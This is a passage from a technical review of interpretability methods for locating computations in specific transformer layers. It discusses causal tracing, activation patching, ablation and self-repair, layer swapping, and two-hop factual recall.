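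The decomposition meets this standard only in part. With just the important pieces, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after about a tenth of its training. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25.3 after 160 steps, so a longer search can still break the description. But when the method was given up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders kept finding more latents as their dictionaries grew. The stable count is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model's own structure.

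Many of the pieces in attention sublayers spanned several heads, so a single head is often too small a unit. It is still unclear whether a single layer is also too small, because every piece lies within one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces across matrices but rarely used it, since most pieces made sense on their own. In larger models, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes only one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, so it cannot reveal a mechanism that spans layers.

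## What patching and ablation say about where a layer is needed

Most claims that a behaviour needs a particular layer rest on simpler experiments than splitting weights. Researchers change some activations while the model runs, measure the effect on the output, plot it against depth and look for the peak. The meaning of that peak depends on choices that the plot does not show.

### Causal tracing

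Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts. For each fact they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
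3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the residual stream at one token position and one layer with its saved clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ for its probability when the state $h$ is restored. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

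$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to a little over 8%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, restoring a single state recovered the most at layer 15, an average of 8.7 points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, and restoring the very last one recovers all 18.6 points. This is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

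Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP or attention sublayers instead of the whole stream. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They propose that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

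Newer models show much the same pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four of them, including two that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in MLPs, and a late site, mainly in attention. Qwen and Dream also showed a smaller contribution from early attention. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a fast approximation to patching and found two sites in every language model it tested, with both MLPs and attention active at the early one. It found no early site in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model.

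### Ten layers at a time

The figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at once. Meng and colleagues used these windows because restoring one layer at a time had "generally negligible" effects. The study of diffusion models restored windows for the same reason. Meng and colleagues plotted each result near the middle of its window, so the highest point, at layer 17, shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. If only layer 17 mattered, every window that contained it would have the same effect, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

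Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. They then compared each sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With the original study's noise and probability measure, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

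Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the difference. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from flowing between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone. Measuring effects in probability can also create a gap by itself. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 8 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), and restoring any of ten MLPs adds 1 to the right answer's logit, whatever the others do. If these are the only two answers, restoring one MLP raises the right answer's probability from 0.03% to 0.09%. Ten such gains add up to 0.6 percentage points, but restoring all ten MLPs together raises the probability to 88%. Measuring in probability can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda usually found a gap of at least 20% with other measures too.

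Meng and colleagues suggested that information accumulates over the middle layers, and conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. They did not claim that one layer recalls the facts, and reading their plot to mean that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at layer 17 goes beyond what they tested.

### Restoring and damaging

Causal tracing tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to bring back the answer in a corrupted run. The reverse experiment puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that these experiments are not mirror images. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, which produces the output:

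| Rule for C | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | output stays wrong | output breaks |
| C needs only one of A and B | output recovers | output survives |

If C needs both A and B, restoring only A does not change the output, because B is still corrupted. A still holds half of what C needs, so *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that teaches patching to non-experts, is wrong in this case when it explains that an unchanged output means "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". If either A or B is enough for C, damaging only A does not change the output, and a researcher who relied on damage alone would miss both.

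Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". Damaging either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect, but restoring the neuron's output is enough, because the saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". A clean activation at layer 15 likewise contains the results of the earlier layers that fed into it, so its success in causal tracing does not imply that those layers contributed nothing.

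Only damaging a layer tests whether it is *needed*, in the sense used earlier. People often cite the peak in causal tracing as if it tested this too.

### How the set-up moves the peak

Zhang and Nanda repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring a window of five MLPs at a time. Corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak was barely noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

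They suspect that noise does more to the model than hide the subject. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full preference for "Mary" when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it when it was noise. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise.

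The layer that seems to matter also depends on how success is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda plot one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium using several measures. The rank of the right answer jumps at about layer 15, while its probability jumps at about layer 17, where the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers rises only modestly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%, so a plot of probabilities emphasises layers that raise the logit when the token is already fairly likely. Both papers recommend the difference in logits, although it can also rise when a patch merely damages the model and makes the wrong answer less likely.

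Even the finding about the last subject token depends partly on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. The decisive token also varies between facts. For "Windows Media Player", Meng and colleagues found that it was "Windows".

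### When information leaves a token

Patching the whole residual stream at one token position raises a different problem. Suppose two prompts differ only in a one-token subject, an MLP in layer 5 looks up the subject's city, and attention in layer 20 copies the city to the last token. Patching the subject's position anywhere before layer 20 recovers the answer completely, because the remaining layers at that position then do what they did in the clean run. Patching it after layer 20 recovers nothing, because the last token has already received the wrong city. Patching the last token instead recovers nothing before layer 20 and the full answer after it.

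If the lookup happened at layer 15 instead, both curves would stay exactly the same. They change only at layer 20, where information moves from one token to another, so we can't tell from them which layer turned the name into a city.

Real subjects usually have several tokens, which may explain much of the rise before the peak at layer 15. A clean state at "Needle" in the first layer contains nothing about "Space" until attention brings it in. Meng and colleagues have better evidence about the lookup itself. They restored a state at the subject but held all the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. The MLPs between these depths must therefore be turning the early state into one that is useful later. Because the test freezes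 many MLPs together, it supports a range of layers rather than a single one.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) shows how easily one could mistake a transfer of information for a computation. It studies how language models recover when some input tokens are corrupted. In early layers, patching the corrupted positions had the largest effect, but by layers 3 to 4, patching the clean positions had the larger effect. This switch appears to mark the point at which a gradual process had moved enough information, rather than a repair that happens only in those layers. At the clean positions, attention in each layer from 0 to 4 had added a roughly equal amount. In a small controlled model, removing all eight attention heads in one layer also left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the choice of layer.

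### When later layers make up for a missing one

An ablation can also have too small an effect. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two quantities, both measured on the logit of the model's top token:

- The direct effect is what the sublayer's own vector contributes to the logit, with every other sublayer's output held fixed.
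- The total effect is how far the logit falls when the researchers replace the vector and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated attention in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would appear to contribute only 0.3. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that had been an earlier explanation for such effects.

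Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads in several model families and on ordinary text. The size of the repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved after an ablation. Some heads in the very last layer also seemed to be repaired, even though no later layer could do it. The cause was normalisation. If the model divides the stream by $S$ before the ablation and by $S'$ after it, the change in the right answer's logit is

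$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and normalisation scales up everything left in the stream. If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this number as a rough guide.

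### Repair or a standing opposition

Ablation may not be the measure at fault. Rushing and Nanda describe a case in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit changes by only $0.3x$. No other component has taken over the early component's function, even though the result looks like 70% repair. Ablation correctly measures its net contribution as $0.3x$, which the direct effect of $x$ overstates.

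Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether such opposition exists before anyone removes anything. They used pairs of true and false statements and four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint between the pair's two activations, and −1 for the activation from the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of later units, most of them neurons, to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

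$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of the 81 later units, 68 had a clear slope, and lines fitted to three doses predicted two other doses well. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would produce a bend. Fifty-two of the 68 slopes were negative. Suppose a unit with a negative slope has $\text{own}=0$ and $\gamma=-2$. It contributes −2 in the intact model, 0 when the core's signal is removed and +2 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who saw only the first two values would conclude that the ablation had triggered a repair of size 2, even though the unit followed the same rule throughout.

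This is good evidence against emergency backups in this task. It is less conclusive about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Whether or not the result generalises, two studies that both "ablated" a component may have removed very different amounts of its signal, because replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another prompt gives different doses, which also vary from prompt to prompt.

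Whole layers also oppose one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighbouring layers pointed on average in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity about −0.2), while those from layers further apart did not. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that contribution, the opposition weakened, and in some layers the two vectors pointed in partly the same direction instead.

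Along some of the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, the next layer removes nearly everything that was added, and along others it adds about half as much again. If layer 10 fully cancels something that layer 9 wrote, removing that part of layer 9's output would make little difference from layer 11 onwards. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. They did not find the pattern in the GPT-2 family, which much of the early work on localization used, so ablation results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

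### From "removal breaks it" to "it happens there"

People usually infer in one step that if removing layer $L$ breaks a behaviour, the behaviour happens in $L$. This inference needs at least five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. *The behaviour fails when someone removes $L$.* As the four-layer network from earlier showed, whether it fails depends on the measure and on what replaces $L$'s output.
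2. *It fails because $L$'s contribution is missing.* It may instead fail because the ablation creates a state that no input would produce, as noise seems to do in GPT-2. Using an activation from a closely matched prompt reduces this risk.
3. *The contribution is specific to this behaviour.* According to Zhang and Nanda, the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. A researcher needs a control task that survives the same ablation.
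4. *A layer that the behaviour needs is a layer that performs it.* The head that copies "Nobel" is needed for "Prize", but it does not combine the two words. Every layer that supplies an indispensable input passes the same test.
5. *No other layer has an equal claim.* A sequence of steps usually breaks wherever one interrupts it. In the four-layer network, removing any of three layers reduces the output by more than 80%.

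A careful experiment can make the first three likely to hold. The fourth does not hold in general, and without it the experiment shows only that the behaviour needs $L$.

The opposite inference, that $L$ is not involved because removing it changes nothing, is even weaker. Later layers may compensate (self-repair), or two layers may each be sufficient. A large effect from a well-controlled ablation is therefore more informative than a small one. Rushing and Nanda add that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still find the important ones even when it mismeasures their effects.

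The strongest evidence for tying a computation to a particular layer is an effect that is both large and concentrated. In the Llama model that Ahmad and colleagues studied, replacing the value of a single neuron in layer 18 with its value from the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the preference for the right verdict. Few claims about a layer are better supported than the claim that this model's verdict depends heavily on a neuron in layer 18. But that neuron depends on input from earlier layers, and nearly half of the preference remained after the replacement.

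### What a careful layer profile establishes

A layer profile plots an intervention's effect against depth. A careful researcher compares matched prompts, tries single layers before windows of layers, both restores and damages activations, and includes a control task. Suppose restoring the residual stream at the subject's position brings back the answer at layer 12 but not at layer 20, while restoring it at the last token brings back the answer at layer 20 but not at layer 12. On those prompts, the information that distinguishes the subjects must have left the subject's position somewhere in layers 13 to 20. If damaging attention in those layers also breaks the answer but not performance on the control task, the intact model needs that attention for this behaviour.

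These are real findings about depth, and they can be quite precise if the curve changes over one or two layers, but they apply only to the difference between the chosen prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" can show where a model handles landmarks, but it misses components that treat both alike, such as those that recognise that the answer should be a city.

A layer profile can't show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or also directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to intervene on a single connection, as the handoff test does.

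## Whether the order of layers matters

A layer profile is worth reading closely only if layer 12 does something that layers 11 and 13 don't. Experiments on trained networks have cast doubt on this, and they suggest an argument against asking about single layers at all:

1. If someone can swap two layers, or drop one of them, with little effect on the output, nothing important turns on which of them does the work.
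2. The middle layers of a large network tolerate both.
3. So it is idle to ask which middle layer performs a computation.

Unlike the argument from free placement, which was about networks that training might have produced, this argument is about the network that training actually produced. Pointing to the trained weights therefore doesn't answer it.

### Deleting and shuffling layers

The evidence for the second premise goes back to image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do. With three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ and input $y_0$, the output is

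$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))\big)$$

The input can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes to the output, and deleting one block leaves half of them. VGG, an older design without a running sum, has only one route. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, deleting any layer of a trained 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a residual network with 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, and the error rate was still only around 20% after ten blocks were deleted. When the researchers swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of models whose outputs are averaged.

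The routes are not separate models, though, because the blocks are non-linear. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, also found that the ensemble gets deeper during training. At first, it lies mostly at less than half of the network's depth.

Language models are robust in a similar way. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but that interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer.

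Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, treated the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, more roughly. From least to most harmful across a set of benchmarks, the treatments were:

1. running the layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in, three times over
2. running them in a random order
3. running them in reverse
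4. running them side by side once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each one with a copy of the central layer

The results with copied layers count against the argument. If the middle layers all did the same job, copies of layer 16 could replace the others, but using copies hurt performance more than leaving the layers out. The layers also seem to depend on one another's outputs. When they run side by side once, none of them receives the others' outputs. Repeating the process makes those outputs available to them, and this improved performance. Sun and colleagues infer that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different operations on it.

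Order matters more for some tasks than for others. Most of the treatments did the greatest damage on science exam questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Order can also matter a lot outside language. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tests transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, their accuracy was 0.806 with the layers in their learned order, 0.682 in reverse and 0.650 in a shuffled order. So the second premise holds for many language models on ordinary text, but is doubtful for tasks that take several steps of working.

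### Replacing a layer and exchanging two layers

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of layer swap, which the first premise treats as a single test. Replacement copies layer $j$'s weights into layer $i$'s place, so layer $j$ runs twice and layer $i$ doesn't run at all. Exchange switches the two layers' positions, so each still runs once.

Both tests use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over next tokens, and let the subscripts show what someone has done to the layers. Averaging over prompts $x$, the two distances are

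$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j)=\max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}\big),\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i}\big)\Big)$$

$$d_{\text{exch}}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}\big)$$

Some algebra shows why they can disagree. Suppose layer $i$ comes just before layer $j$, the stream entering them is $x$, and they add $g_i$ and $g_j$. Exchanging them changes the stream by

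$$\big[g_i(x+g_j(x))-g_i(x)\big]-\big[g_j(x+g_i(x))-g_j(x)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in what one layer adds to the stream when the other layer runs first. By contrast, replacing layer $j$ with a copy of layer $i$ changes the stream by $g_i(x')-g_j(x')$, where $x'=x+g_i(x)$, which is the full difference between what the two layers would add at $x'$.

In the four-layer network from earlier, layer 3 adds nothing and layer 4 applies the threshold. Exchanging them leaves every output unchanged, but replacing layer 4 with a copy of layer 3 reduces the output to 0. So it matters which of the two layers does the computation, even though their order doesn't matter. The first premise is therefore false if "swap" means exchange.

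Garcia argues that if swapping two layers barely changes the output, each layer's contribution must be nearly independent of the other's. That does not follow, because each layer may change the other's contribution by the same large amount, and these changes cancel when the two orders are compared. For example, if two layers each double the same number, starting from 1 gives 4 in either order. The second layer adds 2, but it would add only 1 if the first had not already run.

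Garcia used 100 prompts to measure the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. Eighteen pairs were below 0.05, the threshold for "strongly swap-similar", and 98 were below 0.10. Nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8. Every pair that included the first layer (0) or the last (23) reportedly had a distance above 2.0. That can't be quite right, because the paper also reports that layers 0 and 1 were the only neighbours above 0.10, and layers 22 and 23 are neighbours too.

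The two tests agree on this model, but not on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Among the 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, 18 had an exchange distance below 0.10, while no pair had a replacement distance that low. For the pair of layers 25 and 26, the exchange distance was 0.056 and the replacement distance was 0.334. The tests also led to different choices of which layers to remove. Removing the layers chosen by exchange (15, 17 and 20) raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing those chosen by replacement (28, 31 and 32) raised it by 48.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B the two tests again led to different choices, but removing either set of three layers raised perplexity by about 40%.

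Training seems to create the gap. In Pythia-1.4B, the replacement distance between neighbouring layers was on average 0.034 larger than the exchange distance before training and 0.403 larger after it. So the layers became harder to substitute for one another, even where their order still mattered little.

A low replacement distance comes closer to supporting the first premise, but it is an average over prompts. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the closest pair, the average was 0.036, while the highest single value was 0.25. If replacing a layer ruined the output for one prompt in 200, with a divergence of 5, and didn't affect the others, the average would be 0.025. That is low enough to count as "strongly swap-similar", although the layer is essential for that one prompt.

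Removing a layer is no better a test of whether its computation matters, because later layers may compensate. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which add up to 17.0%. Removing all three at once raised it by 22.3%.

### Whether later layers compose or refine

The argument might survive in a weaker form if most layers did the same kind of work, such as making small corrections to a prediction that is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether later layers build new results out of earlier ones or only refine the prediction. They studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer $\ell$ wrote:

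$$\frac{\lVert (h_\ell-h_{\ell-1})-(\tilde h_\ell-\tilde h_{\ell-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell-h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the stream in the run with the skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, although it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier token positions had almost no effect on the positions that followed. The researchers concluded that these layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results for later use.

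If models solved problems by composing steps, we would also expect harder problems to use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues took 20 questions at each level of difficulty and calculated the average depth of the layers used, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. The average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen2.5 models, including versions trained to reason at length. Those versions seem to reason better because they write more tokens, not because they use more layers per token.

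*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in which each of $\ell$ layers makes an independent estimate of the right update, with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the stream averages these estimates. The average then has variance $\sigma^2/\ell$. For small errors, the extra loss is proportional to this variance, so the depth-dependent part of the loss should fall as $1/\ell$. Fitting about 200 models from the Chinchilla study gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, compared with the predicted 1. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, smaller angles.

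This is the best support for the weaker argument, but it describes the average token, so a lookup that only a few tokens need would hardly show up in it. The layers also don't act independently. Patrawala and colleagues found that doubling what one layer writes makes the next layer counteract it more strongly.

Csordás and colleagues themselves found signs of composition. When they ran a version of the handoff test on every pair of layers, they found a few pairs, not always close together, in which the later layer depended heavily on the earlier one. Small models they trained from scratch on maths problems also used more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) revisits the question using a relational reasoning task with a one-token answer. Some larger pretrained models reached plausible answers to easier problems in fewer layers, and the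 evidence was strongest in models trained further on the task. So transformers are not always insensitive to difficulty.

### When the second lookup comes too late

Two-step factual questions show most clearly that depth can matter. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first find the performer, John Lennon, and then Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question does not name, is called the bridge entity. If the model takes both steps, the second lookup has to happen in later layers than the first, and those later layers must have access to the fact that Ono is Lennon's spouse.

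*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) sets out how much storage a model needs to answer two-step questions. Suppose there are $N$ people and $R$ relationships, such as "boss" or "best friend", and each relationship links a person to one other. Storing these facts takes about $NR\log_2 N$ bits, and storing the answer to every two-step question takes $NR^2\log_2 N$. A program could store the facts once and look them up twice. A transformer can't return to an earlier layer, so it may need a second copy of the facts in later layers. With 20 relationships, a second copy doubles the storage, while memorising every two-step answer takes 20 times as much as storing the facts once.

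Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions of this kind. They removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To find where each entity appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state from the stream into another prompt and checks whether the model then describes the entity. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the end of the prompt. These averages cover only the cases in which Patchscopes found the entity, 49% for the bridge and 71% for the answer.

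The researchers also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average for these questions, compared with 8.9 for questions the model got right. They suspected that the second lookup started in layers that lacked the necessary fact.

Back-patching copies the state at one token from a later layer back to an earlier layer and lets the model continue from there. It adds no weights and no information that the model had not computed itself. In one experiment, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the questions the model had failed, depending on the model and the token.

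The range overstates what any fixed repair would achieve, because a 32-layer model offers 496 ways to copy a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and a case counted as a success if any of them worked. Back-patching also gives the state both access to early layers and more layers in which to finish, so it can't distinguish between a fact missing from the later layers and a lack of layers to finish the computation. In both cases, the same state led to the right answer when it entered at one layer but not at another, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it doesn't matter which layers perform the computation.

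Later work supports the practical finding. *Auto-Patching* (2025) also patches states between layers on two-step questions. With the source and target fixed five layers apart, accuracy was highest for source layers 10 to 12. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites a result by Yu and colleagues (2025) that letting lower layers attend to higher ones improves answers to multi-step questions.

The proposed order of steps is more controversial. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. They considered only questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly and for which both the first bridge entity and the final answer could be decoded. The answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37.2% of two-step questions, 46.0% of three-step questions and 69.8% of four-step questions. On average, the expected order held for two steps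 but had reversed by four. Their explanation is that the wording of a question can activate likely answers at the last token before the model has worked through the steps.

This is a good reason not to infer the order of steps from the order in which results become readable, but it is weaker evidence about which steps the model uses. Corrupting early states at the last tokens of the prompt hurt Llama3-8B's answers much less than corrupting states at the subject. In GPT-J, a weaker model, the early states at the last tokens mattered more. So the stronger model may carry an early guess without relying on it much.

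*Layer-Order Inversion* also reinterprets back-patching. On this account, copying a late state to an early layer strengthens the early guess, so back-patching could work even if the second lookup did not come too late. But this explanation also assumes that an early layer can do something with the state that a late layer did not.

A model may answer some questions in two steps and others in one. In *MicroLens* (2026), researchers asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the last token, "Texas" became readable at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the token for Dallas made the model answer "Sacramento", so the model uses the intermediate result. For similar questions about countries, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city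 to capital.

Two-step questions can also fail because the second lookup receives the wrong input, not only because of lateness. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies facts added to a model by fine-tuning. The model could state the new fact but often didn't use it in a two-step question. Replacing the bridge entity's state with the original model's representation of the right entity raised accuracy on Qwen2.5 from between 0.21 and 0.28 to about 0.55. In the cases this corrected, the second lookup itself worked.

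### Early, middle and late

If a single layer number often claims too much, a rougher location may still be informative. Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join pieces of words and names | attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build up meanings in context | probes for word sense do best near the middle |
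| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidate tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | remove unsuitable candidates | neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

The stages are a hypothesis, and some of the evidence can be interpreted differently. Csordás and colleagues point out that the decline in attention to nearby tokens could mean that later layers attend more widely, not that they have finished combining words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) suggest describing the early layers differently. The logit lens shows mostly common words there, which they interpret as first guesses that later layers refine using context.

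There is better evidence that relative depth carries over between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the stream at each layer of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from the stream at each layer of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. Layer 14 of the smaller model therefore corresponds more closely to the larger model's layer 24 than to its layer 14, so "about halfway through" is a better description than "layer 14" when comparing the two.

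Even a coarse location depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues looked for the layer where the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B switches from building features to refining its prediction. On a test of common sense, the layers changed at layer 43 from mostly erasing what was in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. But the logit lens came reasonably close to the final prediction only at layer 60 or 61, depending on the criterion. "Late" could mean the last third of this model or its last few layers. The logit-lens measures were also unstable. In one 1.5B model, one of them put the transition at layer 1 for school maths and at layer 24 for competition maths.

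In some architectures, the same layer can be early for one input and late for another. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a model that sets the order of its layers separately for each problem. On sudoku and maze puzzles, different orders produced different solution strategies, and the researchers could control which strategy the model used by setting the order themselves.

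For ordinary transformers, a rough range of layers can be a correct answer even when a single layer is not, as long as the answer names the measure and the kind of input. Such an answer is most reliable at the two ends of the network and least reliable at the boundaries between stages. It can also omit the most important fact, such as the order of the steps. In the question about Dallas, "Texas" and "Austin" both reached the last token in late layers, so calling both steps "late" leaves out that the model finds the state before the capital.

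## Where a fact is found and where it can be edited

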